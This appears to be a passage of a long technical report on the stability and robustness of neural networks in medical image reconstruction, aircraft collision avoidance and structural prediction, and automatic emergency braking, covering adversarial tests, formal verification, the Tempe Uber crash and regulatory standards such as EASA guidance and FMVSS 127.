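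A network with a low gain can therefore still hallucinate. Suppose its Lipschitz constant is L, it recovers an image with a lesion to within δ, and the lesion changes the measurements by at most δ. The measurements of an otherwise identical healthy patient, with noise of up to δ, are then within 2δ of the ill patient's, so the network's outputs for the two patients differ by at most 2Lδ. The healthy patient's reconstruction is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the lesion. If L = 10 and δ = 0.01, this distance is at most 0.21, while the lesion has size 1, so the network shows a lesion in the healthy patient for any noise of up to δ, even though it is robust to noise.

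Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to recover a brain image with two artificial details, using 20% of the MRI measurements. One detail, a Mickey Mouse figure, lay in the kernel, and the network added it to brain images that didn't contain it. The other, a thumb, changed the measurements considerably, and the network drew it only where it belonged.

The limit doesn't matter for a detail like the thumb. If a detail with D = 1 changes the measurements by m = 0.8, the required gain is only 1, and a network that misses it has a fault that better training could fix. The limit also matters only if both images could come from real patients. Classical methods have robustness guarantees because they assume images have a simple structure, and because the scanner, under suitable conditions, gives clearly different measurements for any two such images that differ clearly.

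The paper also says that hallucinations "are not rare events", but its theorem proves only that random noise causes them with a probability above zero, which could still be tiny. The version that guarantees a high probability requires noise with a specially chosen average, and scanner noise usually averages to zero. The paper does include one MRI example in which noise with a zero average made a network remove part of the image.

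### Three tests on six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) had already tested six published networks for such faults. In the first test, they searched for a tiny perturbation that changed the reconstructed image as much as possible. In the second, they added small but clearly visible details, such as card symbols and letters, and checked whether these still appeared in the reconstruction. In the third, they changed the number of measurements, since taking more should improve the image.

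The table gives the results described in the article. A dash means that it describes none.

| Network | Scan, share or number of measurements | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe errors | Clearly visible | Better image |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Severe errors | Clearly visible | Not possible |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | Severe errors | Partly lost | No improvement |
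| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Moderate errors | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | All lost | Much worse image |

Deep MRI and Ell 50 have nearly opposite faults. Deep MRI reproduced symbols it had never seen in training, but an invisible perturbation gave its images false features that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. Ell 50, which was trained only on pictures of ellipses, removed every symbol and letter. This is excessive invariance, because two different bodies produce the same picture. Antun and colleagues report that networks that did very well on one of these tests tended to do very badly on the other. However, six networks are too few to establish a rule, and MRI-VN had trouble with both tests.

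The third test matters because some MRI scanners let the operator choose the number of measurements for each scan. An operator who collects more data to get a clearer image could get a worse one.

### A comparison with a classical method

Antun and colleagues designed perturbations to harm the networks, then gave the same perturbed data to classical methods, which were hardly affected. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, made the comparison fairer by searching for the worst noise separately for each method. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimization, which they tuned for each noise level.

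In every task, at least some networks were as robust to worst-case noise as the classical method. One task used real knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection, with 17,178 measurements for 102,400 pixels. On this task, the networks had smaller errors than the classical method under both random and worst-case noise. Under strong worst-case noise, the classical method blurred fine details. The networks kept the centre of the knee largely intact but added tiny false vessels to the surrounding fat.

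Some of the false features came from the measurements themselves. In a task with simulated ellipses, the researchers gave the classical method the same noisy measurements that had made a network draw extra ellipses, and it drew them too. The noise had added the trace of an ellipse to the measurements, so a method that ignored that trace would also have missed a real ellipse with the same trace.

Genzel and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Antun and colleagues to training without noise. In a task with handwritten digits, the error of a network trained on noise-free measurements rose sharply when the worst-case noise reached about 15% of the signal. Adding random noise to the training measurements prevented this. They suspected that the networks in the earlier study had been trained without noise. But Antun and colleagues list AUTOMAP as trained with added noise, and it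 still failed, so noise-free training can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies also measured different things. Genzel and colleagues mainly report the average error over the whole image. A lesion of 10 pixels covers only 0.01% of one of their knee images, so it could disappear without changing the average much. Their results are good evidence that networks can resist noise as well as a classical method, but weak evidence that networks preserve small lesions.

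The amount of noise used in training also affects the balance between accuracy and robustness. Gottschling and colleagues trained three copies of a network from Genzel and colleagues' study, one with no noise, one with a little and one with a lot. The more noise a network was trained with, the more robust it was and the less accurate it was on clean measurements. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analysed the same trade-off for problems that have enough measurements but amplify noise. Other researchers have built networks with proven robustness, such as the FIRENETs that Buğday and colleagues describe.

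Morshuis and Baumgartner (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, aimed worst-case noise and small rotations at the diagnostically important parts of an image and found that both could remove diagnostic information. A U-Net and the more advanced E2E-VarNet, which repeatedly checks its image against the measurements, were about equally vulnerable. In 2026, Buğday and colleagues still found no consensus on whether classical methods are more robust than neural networks.

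### Small features that disappear

Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, looked for missed details. Networks that reconstruct knee scans tend to lose rare small features, such as meniscal tears. This may happen because the shortened scan doesn't record the feature at all, or because the scan records it faintly and the network leaves it out.

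The group's follow-up study, *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), tested this by adding artificial features of 10 connected pixels to knee images. For each image, the software tried 11 random shapes and positions and kept the one the network reconstructed worst. The study counted a feature as missed if the error in and around it exceeded a set limit. In more than 99% of cases, the feature had left a measurable trace in the shortened scan, so the networks were failing to use information in their input.

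The researchers then trained the networks on images with such features, using the loss

error over the whole image + 10 × error around the added feature.

They call this robust training, but unlike in ordinary adversarial training, when the software adds a feature to the input, it also adds that feature to the correct output. This rewards the network for responding to the change, which makes it more sensitive.

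| Network | Scan speed-up | Missed after ordinary training | Missed after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4 times | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| U-Net | 8 times | 93.0% | 13.4% |
| I-RIM | 4 times | 10.6% | 0.01% |
| I-RIM | 8 times | 91.0% | 2.9% |

These rates describe the worst of 11 attempts. If the feature in each attempt had the same independent chance of disappearing, a chance of 18% would be enough to produce a rate of 89%. The improvement is still very large, and overall quality barely fell. For the U-Net at the lower speed-up, a standard score for similarity to the full-data image went from 0.721 to 0.719. Neither the missing features nor their return could be detected from that score.

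The benefit for real lesions was much smaller. A radiologist saw only slight improvements. The researchers also trained a second network to recognise lesions in small patches of the images and ran it on the U-Net's output at the higher speed-up.

| Images | Detection rate | Healthy patches recognised | Lesion patch scores above a healthy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, ordinary training | 60.1% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
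| U-Net, artificial features | 62.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| U-Net, real lesions | 67.9% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Full data | 78.4% | 80.5% | 87.9% |

Training with real lesions raised the detection rate by almost 8 percentage points but also caused more false alarms. The metric in the last column, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, improved by less than 1 point. Lowering the threshold might have achieved much of the same effect.

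The artificial features probably differ too much from real lesions. For I-RIM at the lower speed-up, training with real lesions reduced the average error around real lesions by 9%, but the miss rate for artificial features rose from 10.6% to 17.4%. Calivá and colleagues suggest using more realistic features. As with the paired images for robots, the network becomes sensitive to the changes in its training examples, so doctors have to help choose those examples.

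### Diffusion models and recent attacks

Diffusion models, a newer way to reconstruct images, learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in many small steps. During reconstruction, the software also adjusts the picture to fit the scanner's measurements. The model fills in what the scanner didn't record with details typical of its training images, so the result can look sharp even when the data are poor.

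The limit on gain also applies to a diffusion model once its starting noise is fixed. Running the model several times with different starting noise can reveal some of the uncertainty. If a lesion appears in only half the images, the measurements don't determine whether it exists. But a lesion that appears in every image isn't necessarily real, since the model may fill a gap in the measurements the same way each time.

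*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) shows that the step-by-step process can also amplify small numerical errors, and proves that this almost certainly happens as the number of pixels grows without limit. It covers images in general, so it doesn't show how often medical scans would be affected. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) proposes a sampling method intended to reduce hallucinations.

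Buğday and colleagues tested a U-Net and an E2E-VarNet with attacks that aimed to add a specific false detail, a short white line, to brain and knee images. They used software to search for a small change to the measurements that would produce the line and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A simple formula produced almost identical images from the original and altered measurements, with a similarity score of about 1.00 out of 1. When the networks reconstructed the images, the score fell to between 0.68 and 0.98.

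They conclude that both networks hallucinate easily and that standard quality scores can't reliably detect it. The evidence for the line itself is less clear. They judged success mainly by how close the result came to the target image, but this measure depends on the units of the pixel values. A score of 0.68 for the U-Net's brain images also suggests that much more changed than a short line. The results do show that very small changes to the measurements can greatly alter these networks' output.

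A Lipschitz limit on later software doesn't solve the problem. After reconstruction, a second network often segments the image by marking the pixels that belong to an organ or a lesion. A segmentation network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 won't amplify errors in the image, but if the reconstruction network has a gain of 80, the two together may also have a gain of up to 80. And if the reconstruction network has erased a lesion, the segmentation network can't mark it.

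### Setting a target from the lesion and the noise

Doctors can first name the smallest lesion that would change a patient's treatment. Engineers then use the matrix A to calculate how much this lesion changes the measurements for different shapes and positions, and call the smallest change m. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement.

The ratio m/σ limits how well any method can do. In the easiest case, the radiologist knows exactly what the lesion would look like and where it would be, and only needs to decide whether it is there. For independent Gaussian noise and an alarm threshold halfway between the values expected with and without the lesion, the best possible error rates are as follows.

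| m/σ | Lesions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Real searches are harder because nobody knows in advance where the lesion is. If the software uses knowledge of how common lesions are to do better than the scan alone allows, the extra accuracy comes from other patients' data. Granstedt and colleagues make the same point about reconstruction in general. No later processing can recover diagnostic details that the scanner didn't measure.

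Suppose the doctors accept error rates of 2.3%. Then m/σ must be at least 4. If σ is 0.05, the lesion has to change the measurements by at least 0.2. With D = 1 and e = 0.1, the network then needs an average gain of at least 0.8/0.2, or 4, along the lesion's pattern. Typical noise along that pattern moves the image by about 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, a quarter of the change the lesion causes. The engineer can use these two numbers as a minimum response and a tolerance. The gain can be much lower in directions that correspond to no possible lesion.

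If the scan gives m = 0.01 instead, m/σ is 0.2 and even the best method does little better than guessing. Training can't fix this, so the hospital has to collect more measurements, reduce the noise or accept a larger minimum lesion size. Evidence from knee scans suggests the acceptable speed-up can be quite limited. Calivá and colleagues cite one study in which doctors could interchange network images from scans up to 4 times faster with ordinary ones, although some relevant features still led to different opinions. In a 2020 competition, several radiologists judged that none of the images from scans 8 times faster would be acceptable in a clinic.

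The finished system then needs a test on the task itself. Engineers can insert lesions of the chosen size at many positions, add realistic noise, and ask radiologists to read the reconstructed images without knowing which contain a lesion. The test should count both missed and invented lesions. Granstedt and colleagues also recommend testing on real scans for which later follow-up has established the patient's disease. They warn that doctors may use one image for several purposes, and a change that helps with one purpose can make the image worse for another.

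The target also affects how much radiation a patient receives. CT departments aim to keep the dose as low as reasonably achievable while preserving the image quality needed for the diagnosis. A large patient may need a higher dose because their body absorbs more of the X-rays.

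## How do aviation and driving requirements set the balance?

Aircraft manufacturers can write requirements for the network itself, such as how much its output may change when its inputs change by 5%. The US standard for automatic emergency braking sets requirements only for the whole car, which must stop for some objects on a test track and must not brake hard for others.

### Turn advice that has to switch

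ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when and which way to turn. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), a presentation by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and its research partners, lists six inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
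- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation.

The output is one of five pieces of advice: no turn, a gentle left or right turn, or a sharp left or right turn. The original design looks up the advice in a table of about 2 GB. To save space, researchers trained 45 small networks that approximate the table in about 3 MB. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the loss of vertical separation, then gives that network the other five inputs.

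Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks with *Reluplex* (2017), one of the first complete verifiers to handle networks with 300 ReLU functions. To test robustness, they picked five inputs and checked whether the advice could change if each rescaled input value shifted by no more than a set limit, using limits from 0.01 to 0.1. In some cases the verifier proved that the advice could not change, and in others it returned a nearby input with different advice.

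They also checked whether the networks gave required responses. For example, they proved that one network always advises a sharp right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, within stated input ranges. They also found an input on which another network broke a rule about when the advice may change after a gentle left turn. Bak, Tran and colleagues later sped up another exact method on the same networks, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020).

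A network can be right to give different advice for two nearby inputs. If an intruder approaching almost head-on is slightly to the left, the aircraft should turn right, and if the intruder is slightly to the right, the aircraft should turn left. The advice has to switch somewhere in between. An input 1° from the switch can't have a certified radius above 1°, however good the network is, so no fixed radius can hold for every input unless the network always gives the same advice. An engineer who finds a switch has to check whether it is in the right place, for example by comparing it with the original table.

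At a well-placed switch between left and right advice, both turns are about equally safe. The danger is that noise makes the advice alternate. An aircraft that turns right at 3° per second for five seconds changes its heading by 15°, but if the advice changes sides every second, the heading never moves more than 3° from where it started.

Remembering the previous advice can prevent this. Suppose the measured direction is wrong by at most 2° either way, and the system changes its advice only when the intruder appears at least 3° past the centre on the other side. Switching there and back requires a 6° swing in the measured direction, but noise alone can move it by at most 4°. The first piece of advice may still depend on noise, but noise can't keep reversing it. ACAS Xu has the information to do this because it already uses the previous advice to help choose the network.

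Checks on single inputs can't show whether a sequence of turns avoids a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the early prototype's networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

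Networks can also fail to respond to an approaching aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace tested a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But when an intruder flew towards the aircraft and was already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away. A network with this kind of error could still pass a robustness check.

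### A tolerance band for stress in an aircraft part

For a network that outputs numbers, engineers can avoid the problem of switching by allowing small changes in its output. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network at Airbus that predicts the stress in parts of an aircraft's structure. Airlines now tend to replace parts on a schedule that assumes the worst for every aircraft in a fleet. They could adapt the schedule to each aircraft if they knew the stress it had undergone, but a full physical simulation takes too long for everyday use. The network is a surrogate, meaning a fast approximation of that simulation. It takes 216 loads and returns 81 stresses, all on normalised scales.

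The requirement allows each load to be wrong by up to 5% of its value, independently of the others. The permitted change in each stress depends on the original prediction:

- if the predicted stress is 10 or less, it may change by up to 1
- if the predicted stress is above 10, it may change by up to 5%.

The same limits apply to negative values. Airbus calls this shape a bow tie because the band is narrow around zero and widens towards the ends. Experts on aircraft structures chose the numbers. A percentage alone would be too strict for small stresses, since 5% of a stress of 0.1 is only 0.005.

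The allowed change drops from 1 to about 0.5 just above a stress of 10, where the rule switches, and does not return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. Nearly all the violations the researchers found were for stresses above 10.

Airbus used to test such networks by trying random changes to the loads, which takes a long time with 216 inputs and can miss the worst combination. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with three steps. First, an attack searches for load changes that would push each of the 81 stresses out of its band, once upwards and once downwards. If it succeeds for any stress, the test point is unstable. Next, an incomplete verifier, which is fast but can't settle every case, tries to prove the remaining points stable. Finally, a complete verifier checks the points that are still undecided, with a limit of five minutes per point.

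The researchers trained five versions of the network for different lengths of time and reported full results for two, each tested on 1,000 points.

| Result | 2 passes through the training data | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack proved the point unstable | 442 | 448 |
| Incomplete verifier proved it stable | 554 | 529 |
| Complete verifier proved it stable | 4 | 23 |
| Not settled | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
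| Time for the complete verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The method determined whether the network was stable at each of the 1,000 test points. On this network, the proofs only confirmed that the attack had found every unstable point. Ducoffe and colleagues expect attacks to become less reliable as networks become more stable. The results cover only the test points and the loads within 5% of them, so they give no guarantee for the loads in between.

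About 45% of the points were unstable, but the network was not necessarily wrong at all of them, because the requirement may be too strict for the physics. For example, one load might add 30 to a stress and another take away 10, leaving a stress of 20 that is allowed to change by at most 1. If the first load grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the stress rises by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Even a perfectly accurate network would violate the requirement, because the true stress changes by twice the permitted amount. The same happens wherever loads partly cancel, unless the errors in the loads tend to cancel too. The researchers suggest examining whether a looser band would be feasible.

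Like any stability test, the requirement doesn't set a minimum for how much the output must change when the input changes, so engineers have to test accuracy separately. In the table, for example, the network trained for only two passes was slightly more stable than the one trained for 500.

A follow-up, *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), describes attempts to train the network for stability. One method adds altered loads to the training data and penalises errors on them as well. The engineers then had to decide what stress to treat as correct for the altered loads. They could reuse the stress for the original loads, which teaches the network not to respond at all to changes of this size. Or they could use the network's own prediction, moving it to the edge of the tolerance band only if it fell outside, which lets the network respond within the band.

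Some of the resulting networks were stable but not accurate. A second method used an incomplete verifier during training to calculate the range each stress could move within, and penalised any part of that range outside the band. Ducoffe trained a separate network for each of five especially unstable stresses. The share of successful attacks fell by 5–10% compared with the earlier networks.

### What EASA asks for

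The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and lists objectives a company should meet to get a system approved. Companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

EASA calls robustness to ordinary input variation, such as sensor noise, "stability". A company should verify stability throughout the operating domain, including rare combinations of conditions and values at the edge of the permitted range. EASA uses the word "robustness" only for adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera, inputs outside the operating domain and adversarial examples.

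A company has to run both kinds of test twice, first on the trained network and then on the version that will run on the aircraft's computer. Converting a network for that computer can change how it stores and rounds numbers. These changes can matter even for a network with a valid certificate, as Murray's false certificates showed.

None of these objectives contains a numerical tolerance, so the company has to derive one from what the system is for, as Airbus's structural experts did. Other objectives cover the required response. They require the company to measure performance on test data and check the network's behaviour against its requirements, so a constant function could not win approval.

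EASA considers formal methods (techniques based on mathematical proof) promising for showing robustness, but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. A local proof covers only inputs near a given one, not the whole operating domain that the stability objective covers.

For a network with few inputs, engineers can sometimes close this gap. Cofer suggests testing the whole operating domain at high resolution, or rounding the inputs to those in the training data so that the network never receives an unfamiliar one. Five inputs with 100 values each give 10 billion combinations, which a computer can test. The Airbus network can't be tested this way, because even two values for each of its 216 inputs would give about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Rounding makes a network ignore small differences between inputs, so the training inputs have to be close enough together to preserve every difference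 that matters.

Cofer therefore recommended in 2023 that aviation start with networks whose failure would have only minor effects and networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs. The inputs of the second kind are simple enough that engineers may be able to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, even for the most critical functions. Networks that interpret camera images did not yet meet that standard, because they are much larger and their requirements are harder to write down.

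### Monotonicity in the ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a real product in a joint project called ForMuLA and published their report in April 2023. The product is a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment, and maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks.

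One property the project checked was monotonicity, which means that a bearing's estimated life should not rise when measured wear increases and everything else stays the same. If it did rise, a worn bearing could be kept in service. A stability band alone would not prevent this error, because the estimate could rise slightly and still stay inside the band.

Collins also proposed the task as a public test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes three of its networks, which differ in complexity, and three kinds of property. Robustness and monotonicity properties apply around a chosen input, and the monotonicity properties use shifts of 5% to 20%. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs fall within given ranges.

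An if-then property can require a minimum change in output. Suppose one property requires a remaining-life estimate below 100 hours for badly worn bearings, and another requires one above 500 hours for new bearings. A network that satisfies both must change its estimate by more than 400 hours between the two. Neither robustness nor monotonicity can guarantee such a change. Engineers need to know enough about bearings to choose the ranges, but not the exact remaining life at every point.

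### The status of the aviation rules in 2026

Europe is still preparing binding rules for machine learning in aviation. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, intended first for the areas of aviation that the Act names and later for others. The comment period ended in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation, to be set out in a second proposal.

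EASA is also revising its guidance. The proposed third issue is dated 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The industry is writing its own standard for developing and checking aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International, based in the United States, and EUROCAE, based in Europe, are working on it together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. A draft was open for public comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. It is still a draft, and the target is now 31 December 2026, according to the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working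 group responsible.

### What a braking system ignores

An automatic emergency braking system finds objects with a camera, a radar or both, predicts where they will go, and brakes if a crash is imminent. It can brake for nothing or fail to brake for a real obstacle, and both mistakes can happen because the system ignores a difference that matters.

A simple radar may measure an object's distance, speed and horizontal direction, but not its height. A low bridge and a lorry stopped in the road are both large, stationary objects straight ahead, so the radar can give nearly the same readings for both. If the software ignores such readings to avoid braking for bridges, the car will hit the lorry. No threshold or training method can solve this, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. The car needs another measurement, such as a camera image or a radar reading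 of height.

When false detections are brief and random, the software can wait for confirmation. Suppose it checks for obstacles 20 times a second and each check has an independent 1% chance of reporting an obstacle that isn't there. If one report is enough to trigger the brakes, false reports will trigger them about 720 times an hour. If the software requires three reports in a row, false braking falls to about once in 14 hours, and real braking is delayed by only a tenth of a second. But a steel plate in the road can reflect radar in every check, so waiting doesn't help.

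A longer wait can be very dangerous at high speed. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in about 55 metres. If an obstacle is 55 metres away and the car waits a second before braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

### The one-second delay in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the system's decisions in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

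| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified it as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 seconds | Classified it as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
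| 0.2 seconds | Ended the delay, sounded a warning and began to slow down |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not consider that people might cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary although its sensors had been following her across the road. Its predictions were sensitive to a label that should have made little difference, but not to her movement, the most important information it had.

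Because the system produced false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the system would brake hard. If not, it would only sound a warning and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

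The car was travelling at about 69 km/h (19 metres per second) when the delay began. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 25 km/h, rather than at about 63 km/h as it did. The 25 km/h estimate is too low because it ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force.

The delay was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive, and it traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

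Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for the system's reduced sensitivity during the delay. Even an attentive driver typically needs about a second or more to react to a surprise, so one who began to react when the delay started would have had little or no time to brake before the crash. The operator could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg earlier, without help from the system. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed the system to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

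### FMVSS 127, a requirement with two sides

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. It requires the vehicle to avoid any contact in one group of tests and limits unnecessary braking in another. The table shows some of the main tests.

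| Test | Speed of the car | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | 70–100 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right, by day or night | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Adult walking along the road, by day or night | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
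| Gap between two parked vehicles | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

Outside these test ranges, the system doesn't have to avoid contact, but it must still brake when a crash is imminent, at speeds up to about 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.

The limit of 0.25 g is about 2.5 m/s², and braking at that rate for one second slows a car by almost 9 km/h. The standard therefore allows a mild reaction to a steel plate, just as the Airbus requirement allows a small change in stress. A car that never braked by itself would pass both false-activation tests but fail all the others, and a car that braked hard for everything would fail the false-activation tests, so neither kind of constant function can pass.

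The pedestrian tests show how the two demands can conflict. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.65 metres in that time. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and would hit the person with the middle of its front, the person is still about 0.75 metres outside the car's path when braking has to begin, and might still stop and let the car pass. The system therefore has to predict what the person will do, and if it always brakes early enough, it will sometimes brake for people who stop.

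The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group for car makers, raised a similar objection in 2024. It argued that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect, which could cause rear-end collisions. In November 2024, NHTSA amended some details of the standard, including parts of the test procedures and warning requirements, but kept the no-contact requirement. The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. As adopted, the standard applies from September 2029, and from September 2030 for small manufacturers.

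The standard tests collision avoidance more thoroughly than false activation. The no-contact tests cover several situations over wide ranges of speed, partly in the dark, while the false-activation tests cover only two scenes at one speed. NHTSA acknowledged when it proposed the standard that these two tests are only a baseline and can't rule out needless braking elsewhere. A manufacturer could tune a system to ignore steel plates and still sell a car that brakes for bridges or shadows.

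Defect investigations and recalls can deal with such failures after a car is on the road. In March 2025, Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, recalled 258 vehicles because its driving system could brake hard unexpectedly. NHTSA had opened an investigation in 2024 after two Zoox test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Zoox corrected the fault with a software update. The case shows that needless braking can injure people, but not how often ordinary emergency braking goes wrong, because these vehicles drove themselves.

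### Limits on a function and limits on behaviour

A limit on the function can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The proofs for the Airbus network hold for every combination of loads within 5% of a test point, and no number of trial flights could cover them all. But engineers first have to express a danger, such as a cracked part, as a limit on numbers inside the system. If the limit does not match the danger, the proof is still valid but of little use. For example, the Airbus band may reject correct responses, and checks on single inputs did not reveal the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

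A limit on the vehicle's behaviour needs no such translation, because contact with a pedestrian is the danger itself. The test also covers the sensors, software and brakes together, and the manufacturer can use any kind of network. But each test run covers only one situation. To show with 95% confidence that needless braking happens less than once per 100,000 km, testers would have to drive about 300,000 km under realistic conditions without any needless braking, and much further for rarer failures.

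The difference partly reflects what the networks take as input. An engineer can state what a 5% change in a load or in a bearing's measurements should do, but nobody can write a similar rule for the pixel values of every possible street scene. The reason is the same one that leaves CT scans without a distance measure that ranks noise and nodules correctly. Aviation has this problem too when a network must find a runway in a camera image.

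Engineers can also limit a neural network's behaviour while the system is running. Cofer describes a flight demonstration of collision avoidance in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. A separate monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected which plan to follow. The engineers also tested this setup with an intentionally defective network. Such a monitor can work without an explanation of the network's choice, but it needs a threshold for when the predicted distance between the aircraft is too small. Stepping in too early overrides safe routes, but waiting too long may leave the aircraft without room to turn under the backup plan.

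## Who decides how much variation is acceptable?

Structural experts chose the tolerance for the Airbus network, and a US regulator chose the 0.25 g limit on needless braking. Many other networks have no such number set by their industry. International standards and the EU's AI Act set rules for how developers choose and test a tolerance, but developers must supply the number.

### From a property to a criterion

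Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series covers formal methods. In its draft of this part, ISO/IEC (2022) separates a property, such as stability, from a criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether a network has the property. A stability criterion must state at least the following, shown here for the hypothetical braking network:

- the domain, such as obstacle distances from 0 to 50 metres with sensor errors of up to 0.5 metres
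- the range of outputs, such as braking commands from 0 to 1
- the expected behaviour, such as a change of at most 0.25 in the command when an error shifts the reading.

A criterion covers the whole domain, so passing a set of test examples isn't enough to meet it. The developer can also calculate the largest domain over which the output is stable, rather than fixing its size in advance. Someone then has to decide whether that domain is large enough.

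Developers can use a stability criterion only if they already know roughly what the output should be, from experience, a simulation or a solver. ISO/IEC considers such criteria well suited to domains where the correct output stays similar throughout. It advises against them for chaotic systems, in which a tiny change in the input can greatly change the correct output.

The draft described clearly defined attributes as necessary for a domain to be of practical use. The published text, ISO/IEC (2023), requires them, so a developer has to write down the domain's attributes before claiming that a network is stable.

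The draft also requires a sensitivity analysis to prove that the network "stays bounded", which is an upper limit on the response. Engineers then compare the result with what they already know about the system. They might notice that the response is too weak, but the draft doesn't require a minimum.

### Thresholds in the draft of Part 3

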